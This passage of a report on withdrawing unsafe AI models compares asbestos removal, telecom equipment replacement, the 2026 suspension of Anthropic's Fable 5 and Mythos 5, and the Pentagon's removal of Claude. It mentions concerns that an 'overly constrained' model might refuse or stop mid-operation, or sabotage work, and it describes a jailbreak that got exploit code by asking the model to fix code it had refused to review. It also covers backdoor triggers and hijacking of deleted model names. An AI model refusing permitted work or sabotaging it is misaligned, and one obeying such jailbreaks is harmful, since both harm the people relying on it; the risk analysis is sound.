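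By mid-June 2026, smaller companies had finished the work for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42%. About 35% of the companies still reporting had trouble getting new equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others lacked workers or were waiting for permits. Some said prices had risen since their estimates and competition for equipment had increased. A rush to replace an unsafe model could cause similar shortages.

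The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by late May, or 30% of the estimated $4.98 billion cost. Unfinished projects will bring more claims, so the low share does not mean that the estimate was too high. But the original $1.9 billion was clearly too little, and companies repeatedly told the FCC that the shortfall was delaying their work.

### The decision rule

The owner of an unsafe model can compare the expected cost of three choices:

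- **Leaving it in place:** the yearly chance of a failure, times the cost of the failure, times the remaining years of use.
- **Removing it:** the cost of the work, plus the chance that removal goes wrong times the cost if it does.
- **Isolating it:** the cost of isolation, plus the harm that isolation would not prevent.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million failure, and the owner expects to use it for eight more years. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of 0.02 × $5 million × 8 = $800,000. Removing it costs $600,000 and has a 10% chance of causing a $3 million outage, so the expected cost is $900,000. Isolating it costs $100,000 and prevents 75% of the expected harm. The remaining harm adds $200,000, so isolation has an expected cost of $300,000 and is the best choice.

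In a second case, the yearly chance is 4% and isolation prevents only 40% of the harm.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Leave in place | $800,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Remove | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Isolate | $300,000 | $1,060,000 |

Removal is now the cheapest option, but only because both the chance of failure and the share of harm that isolation prevents have changed. If the chance of failure had doubled but isolation still prevented 75% of the harm, isolation would cost $500,000.

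The second result also assumes that the replacement never fails, which is why the court's complaint about substitutes matters. Even a 0.5% yearly chance of the replacement causing a $5 million failure would add $200,000 to the cost of removal and make isolation slightly cheaper.

### When nobody knows the probability

The yearly chance of failure is usually the least certain figure, especially for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. An owner can still work out the chance at which the best choice changes. With the other figures from the example, the results are:

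| Harm that isolation prevents | Leave in place if the yearly chance is | Isolate if it is | Remove if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Below 0.33% | 0.33% to 8% | Above 8% |
| 40% | Below 0.63% | 0.63% to 3.3% | Above 3.3% |

An owner who thinks the chance is between 1% and 5% can confidently choose isolation if it prevents 75% of the harm, but needs a better estimate if it prevents only 40%.

If 100 similar systems ran for a year without a failure, the owner could be 95% confident that each system's yearly chance of failure was below about 3%. This would hold only as long as nobody published the trigger.

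### Discounting and waiting

Removal costs money now, while most of the harm it prevents would come later. If the owner discounts future costs by 5% a year, the expected harm in the second case falls from $1.6 million to about $1.29 million. Isolation then costs about $876,000, slightly less than removal. Because such a small adjustment changes which option costs less, the two are too close for the owner to choose between them using the rule.

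Discounting matters more for asbestos because the disease takes so long to appear. At 5% a year, harm 30 years from now counts less than a quarter as much as the same harm today.

Waiting can also be worthwhile if better information is coming. Suppose fine-tuning may have removed a backdoor, and the yearly chance of failure is equally likely to be zero or 8%. Removing the model would cost $900,000, while leaving it in place would have an expected cost of $1.6 million, based on the average chance of 4%. Removal is the better choice if the decision has to be made now, but a $50,000 test would show within six months whether the backdoor is still there.

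The expected harm during those six months is $100,000. After the test, the owner has a 50% chance of having to spend $900,000 on removal, which adds an expected $450,000. Testing first therefore costs $600,000 on average, a saving of $300,000. If isolation prevented 40% of the harm, it would not be worth using during the test, because it would cost $100,000 to prevent $40,000 of expected harm.

A planned upgrade can be another reason to wait. In the second case, suppose an upgrade in three years already includes the testing and downtime, so removing the model then would add only $200,000, including the risk of an outage. Isolating the model until the upgrade would cost $100,000 and leave $360,000 of expected harm. The total for waiting is $660,000, less than the $900,000 for immediate removal.

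But waiting also has risks. The EPA began work on its asbestos rule in 1979 and took ten years to issue it. The agency reasonably argued that it should not have to measure the risk of every substitute before acting on a serious known danger. An owner who waits should set a date to decide on removal, and decide sooner if an attacker finds the trigger.

### Failures that strike every copy at once

A calculation for one site leaves out possible failures at other sites. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the same model, and each has a 2% chance per year of a failure that costs $5 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year, whether the failures are independent or happen together.

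If failures are independent, about 20 hospitals have one in a typical year, and their neighbours can take some of their patients. If one trigger affects every copy, there is a 2% chance each year that all 1,000 hospitals fail at once and a 98% chance that none do. If they all failed, no neighbour could help, and there would be too few engineers to repair the systems quickly. The $5 million estimate, which depends on help being available, would then be too low.

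If the other figures stay the same as in the first case, removal is cheaper than isolation once a failure costs each hospital more than $20 million. Isolation may also protect the hospitals less than expected, because if they all use the same filter, an input that gets past it at one hospital will probably get past it at the others.

Even a correct average loss can be misleading. An insurer that could pay $100 million every year might go bankrupt if it had to pay $5 billion at once. A government might likewise pay more than the average loss to avoid a day when no emergency department could assess patients normally.

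The risk of a joint failure depends on how the trigger reaches the model. An attacker could send the same text to 1,000 hospitals in minutes, but would have to visit the water company's offline sensors one by one.

Hospitals could avoid all failing at once because of a shared replacement model by switching in stages and choosing different models. If half the hospitals in each area switched first, they could help the others if the old model failed, and the others could help them if the new one failed. The value of removing a model from one hospital therefore depends partly on what its neighbours do, which a hospital would miss if it considered only its own costs and benefits.

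### Choosing which systems come first

If an owner lacks the money or skilled staff to remove every copy, they should rank systems by the benefit of removal per unit of the scarce resource. The benefit is how much removal saves compared with the next best choice, which is often isolation. In an invented example, an organisation has 60 days of engineers' time to divide among four systems.

| System | Benefit of removal | Engineer-days needed | Benefit per day |
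|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | $1.2 million | 10 | $120,000 |
| Patient triage | $1.6 million | 20 | $80,000 |
| Plant control | $3.0 million | 60 | $50,000 |
| Records office | $0.9 million | 30 | $30,000 |

If the organisation started with the largest total benefit, it would spend all 60 days on plant control and gain $3.0 million. If it started with the highest benefit per day, it would fix customer service and triage in 30 days, then have time for the records office but not plant control, and gain $3.7 million in total. It should meanwhile isolate the model in plant control if that costs less than the harm it prevents.

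The ranking is only as reliable as the estimates of harm. If the plant control figure left out possible deaths, or the same fault could shut down several plants at once, plant control might belong at the top.

Instead of ranking companies this way, the Huawei and ZTE programme gave priority to those with two million or fewer customers, then divided the money in proportion to their approved costs. A network with 39.5% of its unsafe equipment replaced may be nearly as exposed as before. Fully funding the most dangerous networks first would probably have reduced the risk sooner, if the FCC could tell which ones they were.

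## How a model is withdrawn from servers, downloads and devices

An organisation that knows which systems to deal with first may still be unable to remove the model itself. If the model runs on a provider's servers, only the provider can switch it off. If people have downloaded it, each of them has to delete their own copy. If it is inside a sealed device, the manufacturer may be the only one with the tools to remove it.

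### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest test of withdrawing a hosted model came on Friday 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, the American company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of partners for finding and fixing software flaws.

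According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told government officials on the Thursday evening that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The next morning officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

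Anthropic kept the models running until it received a written order, which arrived at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The US government used export-control powers to bar every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

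Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 pm, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 pm Amazon's cloud service, which resells Anthropic's models, announced that it was revoking access for all users in all regions (notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. He got the last reply at 9:58 pm, and a minute later he got an error message recommending an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026).

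By Willison's account, the shutdown took about four hours and 40 minutes from the letter, or nine hours from the phone call. The engineering probably took only a small part of that time, since Anthropic's executives were still talking to officials after they learned of the order.

### The disputes over the order

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. They did this partly by asking the model to fix code that it had refused to review for security problems, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*.

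Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Officials gave a far worse account, reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked all of Mythos's cyberattack abilities.

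The outcome fits Anthropic's description better. The government lifted the controls after the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and a filter that specific would have done little against a jailbreak that unlocked everything. But Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, so the filter may not have been the only reason. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the company's defence fit poorly with its marketing, which had presented the model as uniquely dangerous. The two claims are compatible if the jailbreak gave access only to ordinary abilities.

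A senior official also accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said it had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Another source said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

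The disagreement was partly about which models counted as unsafe. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they were less capable than Mythos, so the order covered one model under its two names. Based on Anthropic's tests, an order covering every model that could do what the Amazon report showed would also have included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

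### What customers lost, and what came back

Forrester thinks the shutdown did little damage to businesses, because the models were only days old and most companies had not yet built anything important on them. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in all versions of its Copilot coding assistant that same day, but users could still choose other Claude models. But Scientific American reported that dozens of experts and executives signed an open letter arguing that the order could slow down the people who find software flaws before criminals do.

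The timing was lucky, because a bank that had spent two years adapting its fraud checks to a model would have much more to lose from a Friday night shutdown, even with an older model available.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the big cloud services soon afterwards.

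When Fable 5 returned, the new filter blocked harmless requests more often, including some routine programming work, and passed them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model had got worse. A customer who had tested a product on the June version would have had to test it again, although the model's name was the same.

In the terms used for other unsafe models, Anthropic isolated Fable 5 but did not remove it. It cut the connections to the model but kept the weights, so it could bring the model back in less than three weeks. Isolation suits a suspected fault that the provider may be able to fix. A government that wanted a model permanently removed would also have to confirm that the provider had erased the weights and that nobody else had a copy.

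### Products that switched to another model

Many people used Fable 5 through another company's product. Notion, which makes software for documents and notes, disabled the model at 11:04 pm Eastern time on 12 June and moved customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Cosmic, which makes software for managing websites, did the same for every agent that used Fable 5. Spiro (2026) says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that customers did not have to do anything and their agents never stopped working.

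This is good service, but it can hide the change. Cosmic's customers could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, but any agent the company had moved stayed on Opus 4.8 until the customer switched it back. A customer who missed the announcements might still not know that their agent was running on a different model. If the product had stopped working instead, its owner would at least have learned that it depended on Fable 5.

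Automatic switching could also replace one unsafe model with another. Cosmic's system chooses the best available model from the same provider. That worked in June because the government did not object to Opus 4.8. If the fault had come from training data that both models shared, Opus 4.8 could have had it too. A supplier would therefore need to check its fallback against the definition of the unsafe class before switching to it.

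Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for less obvious connections to the two models, such as aliases (names like "latest" that a provider can point at different models over time) and fallback rules that call a second model when the first fails. The law firm also told them to record when access stopped and which model took over. Nobody has published a count of the products that called Fable 5, so it is unknown how many failed, how many switched to another model, and how many of their users noticed.

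The June case shows that a provider can stop a hosted model worldwide within hours, even when other companies resell it. It is poor evidence of how well customers would cope if the model had been in use for years.

### Why deleting the original does not reach the copies

The developer of an open-weight model has no such switch. It can delete the model's page on Hugging Face or another hub, but this affects only future downloads from that page. A new installation of a program that fetches the model from there will fail, while a machine that already has the files can usually go on using them.

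Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway published, shows how little a deletion can achieve. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, a huge index of online images used to train image generators, contained links to sexual images of children. LAION's managers withdrew the index immediately. Eight months later they released a version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

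Correcting the index did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such images. Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still there. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was maintaining, and did not mention safety.

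Copies posted by other people stayed online. The page for one copy, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, describes it as a mirror of the "now deprecated" original. The hosting company DeepInfra has also offered the model on its own servers. Anyone who reads only that the original is deprecated would think the model was merely old and would have no reason to delete a copy.

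Copies spread partly because some people routinely convert popular models to formats that run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that 3,471 models with their safety training removed had been repackaged an average of 2.4 times each, so deleting an original left the other copies available. Users can also move models between hubs in bulk. The hub Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people, but 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, some using software that automates the job.

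Derivatives are harder still to withdraw, because removing the original model does not remove them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, models with additional pretraining for 16% and compressed models for 4%. Models that have gone through another round of changes account for 7%.

A developer may also withdraw a model from one service but keep it available on others. In autumn 2025 Google removed its open-weight Gemma models from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Developers could still call Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could still run them. Removing Gemma from the website made sense if the problem was the public treating a developers' tool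 as a source of facts, but it would have done very little about a backdoor in the model.

Besides deleting a model's page, a hub could search its site for files with the same hash, compare weights to find compressed and fine-tuned copies, and email the accounts that had downloaded them. But many people download models without logging in, and the hub cannot delete anything from their computers. It can only issue a public warning, which works if they hear about it and want to comply.

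### Datasets that researchers kept using

Withdrawn datasets give a better idea of how long copies survive, because researchers name their data in published papers. In June 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs. Duke University's DukeMTMC went offline the same month. It contained surveillance video that researchers had filmed of people on campus without their consent.

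In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild. VentureBeat reported that more than 120 papers used the withdrawn datasets in the 18 months after withdrawal. MS-Celeb-1M was still available through a file-sharing site, and 20 GitHub projects offered models trained on it. The dataset's licence forbade redistribution, but Peng and colleagues could find the licence only in an archived copy of the deleted website.

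DukeMTMC stayed in use mainly because of derived datasets. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) cites an earlier count of more than 135 papers that used the dataset after its withdrawal, 116 of them in a derived version. A rule that covered only the original files would have missed most of these papers. The count for this one dataset is higher than VentureBeat's for two, so the totals evidently depend on what counts as use.

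Reputable institutions hosted some of the copies. A research group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned-up part of MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a contest at a major conference in 2019, along with models already trained on it, according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020). Entrants might never have visited Microsoft's page or seen that it was gone.

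Use of a withdrawn dataset may eventually fade. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a December 2022 search found four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M, compared with 21 in the earlier research. The decline is hard to judge because the two searches may have used different methods. The later one found no such projects through GitHub's own search and had to use Google.

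When scientific journals retract a paper, they publish a notice that databases can pick up, but many copies of the paper lose the notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a collection of research papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 of the 38,422 retracted papers checked for in the study. For 115 of the 145 papers sampled, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A warning about an unsafe model could get lost in the same way unless it is in the files people copy as well as on the page they came from.

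### When someone else takes over a deleted name

Deleting a model can create a new hazard. A program usually requests a model from a hub by account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, the hub may later let somebody else register the same account name. The new owner can then publish a different model at the old address, and programs that still use the old name will download it without any change to their code or settings.

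In 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, showed that this was possible on Hugging Face. It also found that Google's and Microsoft's cloud model catalogues listed models whose original accounts no longer existed, so customers who had never used Hugging Face directly were also at risk. Moving a model to a new account carries a similar risk, because the hub forwards requests from the old address only until someone else registers the old name.

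The owner of a program can prevent such a substitution by pinning the version, which means asking for one exact set of files, identified by a code that changes if the files change. Few of the projects Yasmin and colleagues examined did this. Organisations can also keep their own copy of each model they depend on.

Both habits protect against malicious replacements but also block legitimate fixes. If a developer corrects an unsafe model and publishes the new weights under the same name, a program pinned to the earlier version will keep loading the old weights. Owners who pin versions therefore need to follow safety warnings more closely than owners who always take the latest files.

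Hubs could solve most of the problem by never reissuing the name of a deleted account or model. They could also leave a notice at the old address giving the reason for the withdrawal, the hashes of the affected files and a recommended replacement. The main public collection of Python packages has a similar system, which lets a maintainer "yank" a faulty release and state why. Installers then skip that release unless a project has asked for that exact version, in which case they install it but show a warning. A hub might block downloads of an unsafe model entirely, but the notice would still help people who already have the files.

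### Updating and recalling devices

Manufacturers can withdraw a model from many connected devices by remote update. They prepare a new version of the software, test it and digitally sign it. Each device checks for updates, downloads the new version, confirms that the signature is genuine and restarts. Careful manufacturers send an update to a small share of devices first, because a faulty update sent to every device could disable them all.

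An update can reach nearly every device and still leave the hazard in place. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the cars a software update over the air. Four months later the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

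Recalls that need a visit are slower and less complete. In 2011 the GAO reported that, on average, about 65% of recalled vehicles were repaired. Owners had moved, sold the car, or decided that the fault was not worth a trip to the garage. The figure is old, and the rate varies widely between recalls. Vehicle recall repairs are free, and every vehicle has a serial number and a registered owner, whereas most products that contain an AI model have no register of owners.

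Medical devices are easier to trace, because hospitals keep equipment records and manufacturers often service the machines. Recalls of devices with AI are already fairly common. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 of 950 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most frequent cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. The FDA also counts corrections made on the spot as recalls, so hospitals did not necessarily return all 60 kinds of device. The figures don't show how many machines the companies reached, because they count only the recalls started.

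In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer uses both methods to remove an unsafe model from 10,000 patient monitors it has sold, 8,000 of which are online. If the update succeeds on 98% of the online monitors, 7,840 lose the model within days. An engineer must visit the other 2,160. If the visits reach 65% of them, the same share as for vehicles, 756 monitors will still contain the model. Some will be in storerooms, and staff may use them again during a busy winter.

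Going from 7,840 monitors to 9,244 could easily cost more than all the earlier work, because each of the extra 1,404 needs a visit. The manufacturer should find out early which monitors are offline, so that hospitals can start isolating them while the visits go on. It should also make sure that a factory reset does not restore the old model. Chrome restored Gemini Nano by downloading it again.

If the manufacturer has closed, nobody may be able to send an update. Devices normally reject software without the manufacturer's signature, and the signing key may have been lost when the company closed. The hospital could then disconnect the device, restrict what staff use it for, or replace it. Buyers could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to leave the signing key and the software with a third party, who would release them if the supplier went out of business. That would not help with devices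 already in use, and somebody would still have to pay an engineer to write the update.

| Route | Who can act | How fast | Share reached | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, called directly | The provider | Under five hours for Fable 5 | All requests to the provider | The weights, past outputs and any leaked copies |
| Hosted model inside another product | The provider, cloud services and product suppliers | The same evening for Fable 5 at Amazon, GitHub and Notion | All requests that end at the provider | Products running on a substitute that their users may not know about |
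| Download from a hub | The uploader or the hub | Minutes, once someone decides | Future downloads from that page | Existing copies, mirrors and derivatives |
| Connected device | The manufacturer | Days to weeks | Probably most devices that check for updates | Devices that are switched off, full or no longer supported |
| Device that needs a visit | The manufacturer and the owner | Months to years | About 65% for US vehicles in older figures | Devices whose owners cannot be traced or do not respond |
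| Device whose manufacturer has closed | The owner | Depends on the owner | Only devices that someone finds | Every device whose owner does not know about the fault |

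## The Pentagon's removal of Claude and the proof that a component is gone

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff and contractors to remove everything made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The order came out of a dispute over contract terms, and nobody had found that Claude was defective. But the Pentagon had to do the same work as the owner of an unsafe model. It had to decide which products the order covered, find them inside other companies' software, replace them, and determine when they were all gone.

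### The dispute and the court rulings

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon objected to giving a company a veto over lawful operations, and later argued that it could not trust Anthropic not to tamper with future models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes both positions.

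In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The California court suspended one declaration that month and overturned it on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can read. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other declaration by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained" models would shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The declaration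 upheld in Washington stayed in force throughout, so the removal of Claude continued.

Anthropic itself could not have removed Claude. The military ran a special version, Claude Gov, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence to contradict Anthropic's account that it could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military had it. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off its public models within hours, but it could not do the same for Claude Gov or check whether the Pentagon had stopped using it.

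### Orders and deadlines

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts.

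Some civilian agencies acted quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had made Anthropic's models unavailable by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. These measures isolated Claude from users but did not remove it or show whether anything else in the agencies' software relied on it.

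The Pentagon gave itself more time, then changed the deadline. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes most of the orders in the table.

| Date | Order | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth's announcement | About 27 August |
| 6 March | First memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer | 2 September |
| 2 April | Second memo from the same office | 29 September |
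| 21 May | Air Force order passing on the memo | None of its own reported |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors | 1 September, with a report due by 1 August |

Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, signed both memos, the first of which the California court dates to 5 March. She gave everyone 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks, starting with those that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Alper (2026) reports in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance by the deadline.

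The second memo was almost identical but restarted the 180 days. It also dropped a phrase calling Anthropic an "unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because the California court had suspended one of the declarations a week earlier.

Only Davies could grant exemptions. A unit had to show that the work was critical to a national security operation and that no viable alternative existed, and it had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The systems that the Pentagon wanted cleared of Claude first were also the most likely to qualify for an exemption. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many exemptions it granted, so an outsider cannot tell whether a critical system had Claude removed early or was exempted.

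The orders were slow to reach some contractors. The Air Force issued its own order 49 days after the second memo, although it was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its notice 49 days after that, in July. Some of its contractors already knew about the deadline, but one that first learned of it from this notice had 23 days to search and 54 days to finish. More than half of the 180 days had passed before that contractor could start.

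Contractors also passed the order to their own suppliers. In April the drone maker General Atomics told its suppliers to read the Pentagon's memo and "take appropriate measures, as needed". Its notice, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), does not explain how to look for Anthropic's products, and it states that it does not authorise suppliers to depart from the terms of an order. A supplier whose product relied on Claude would have had to work out whether it could switch models without breaking its contract.

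### What counted as an Anthropic product

The laboratory's notice covered all "products or services provided by Anthropic" and by its subsidiaries and affiliates. The definition was based on one supplier, so nobody had to work out which version of Claude a system ran. It was still hard to apply, because a contractor could use Claude through a subcontractor's program without knowing it. Contractors used an online form to report what they found, and their reports were limited by what they knew about their own suppliers.

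Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that contractors might find it hard to ensure that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. Such code does not have to involve a model. For example, Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a free standard for connecting AI models to other software, which its competitors also use. Removing that code would be expensive and would not remove any copy of Claude.

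It was also unclear whether the ban covered using Claude to write or check software that did not contain it. According to an industry representative in Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban’s fallout* (2026), some companies used Anthropic's tools only to test a product's security or review its code. Labrynth, which makes software for permit applications, had built its products on Claude. It moved them to Google's Gemini but kept using Claude for its own programming, which it worried the government would also forbid.

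Whether the ban should have covered code that Claude helped write depends on the reason for the ban. If the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse a task or stop during an operation, a finished program that Claude had helped write posed no such risk. If it feared deliberate sabotage, code written by Claude was suspect too. The Pentagon gave both reasons at different times. An order to remove an unsafe model should therefore state the fault it addresses.

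Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's new model Mythos in April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency may have had approval, but this illustrates a problem for any long removal, because a list of systems compiled in March would not have included a model that arrived in April.

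### Swapping the model and rebuilding the work around it

People close to the work disagreed about how hard it would be to remove Claude. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to the software company Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir had worked with Anthropic to put Claude on secure military networks. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, was the most prominent product to use Claude.

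Others described a much slower job. Two sources quoted in Air Force Times said that Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, estimated that replacing a system could take 12 to 18 months because the new one would need certification for military networks.

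Both descriptions can be right, because they cover different parts of the work. Installing a model file or pointing a program at another server is quick if the new model is already approved. But a prompt that works well with Claude may work badly with another model, so engineers have to test each workflow and often rewrite it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". She also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. Nurses could have the same trouble when a hospital changes its triage tool.

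Some staff delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the two sides would settle. An official said people had gone back to using Excel for some of the work Claude had done, such as searching large datasets.

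The way the dispute began helps explain these officials' conduct. They thought Claude was the best tool available, nobody had shown them a fault in it, and a court might reverse the order. Staff would probably cooperate more readily if researchers had published evidence of a backdoor in the model, but they might still delay if the fault seemed remote and the replacement was worse at their daily work.

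In September Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said the Pentagon's mistake was relying on a single model, whoever made it. The case supports him on that point, because a team that already has a second approved model and has tested its workflows on both can remove either one much faster.

### The conflicting accounts of Maven

Speaking to reporters on 10 September about the military's classified systems, Michael said, "I'd say about 90% has transitioned." He added that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, however, the BBC reported that, according to its sources, Claude had still been in Maven the previous week.

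If Michael was right about Maven, the work took less than seven months, and Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 was far too long for the most prominent system. But Michael had a stake in the removal looking quick and painless, because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo that justified declaring it a risk. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and their account does not show how much Claude was doing.

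The two accounts may also describe different things. Michael spoke of work that had "transitioned". A team could have moved its daily work to another model while Claude stayed installed as a spare or a few workflows still called it. Both someone who saw Claude in a menu in October and an official who counted the work as moved would then be telling the truth. An exemption for one part of Maven could have had the same effect.

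The figure of 90% has a similar weakness, because Michael did not specify what he was counting. Suppose a department has moved 90 of its 100 systems, but the other ten handle half of all requests. It has moved 90% of its systems but only 50% of its use of the model. If the ten include the hardest to replace, it may also have done much less than half of the work.

Neither side published anything that would let an outsider decide between the accounts. By contrast, when contractors remove asbestos from a British building, someone else has to confirm the result before people return.

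### Four-stage clearance for asbestos

In Britain, licensed contractors do the most hazardous asbestos removal inside a sealed tent, kept at slightly lower pressure than its surroundings so that air leaks in rather than out. Before anyone may use the area again, an accredited analyst must carry out the four-stage clearance set out in the Health and Safety Executive's guidance.

1. **Preliminary check.** The analyst compares the site with the contractor's plan of work, to see which materials the contractor was supposed to remove. They also check that the enclosure is intact, and that the areas around it and the route used for waste are free of debris.
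2. **Visual inspection.** The analyst enters the enclosure and examines every surface closely, including ledges and the backs of pipes. If they find debris or dust, the contractor has to clean again.
3. **Air test.** Pumps draw air through filters while someone brushes the surfaces to stir up any dust that remains. The analyst counts the fibres on the filters under a microscope. The result should be below 0.01 fibres per millilitre of air.
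4. **Final assessment.** The contractor takes down the enclosure, and the analyst checks that this has not released anything. The analyst then issues a certificate that the area is fit to use again.

The air limit, a tenth of the British workplace limit, is roughly the lowest level that the test can measure reliably on site. An area can pass with asbestos still in it. HSE treats a pass as a sign that the contractor has cleaned properly, not that people could safely breathe air at that limit for years. The visual inspection comes first because a lump of insulation behind a pipe may release no fibres during the air test but many when a plumber knocks it a year later.

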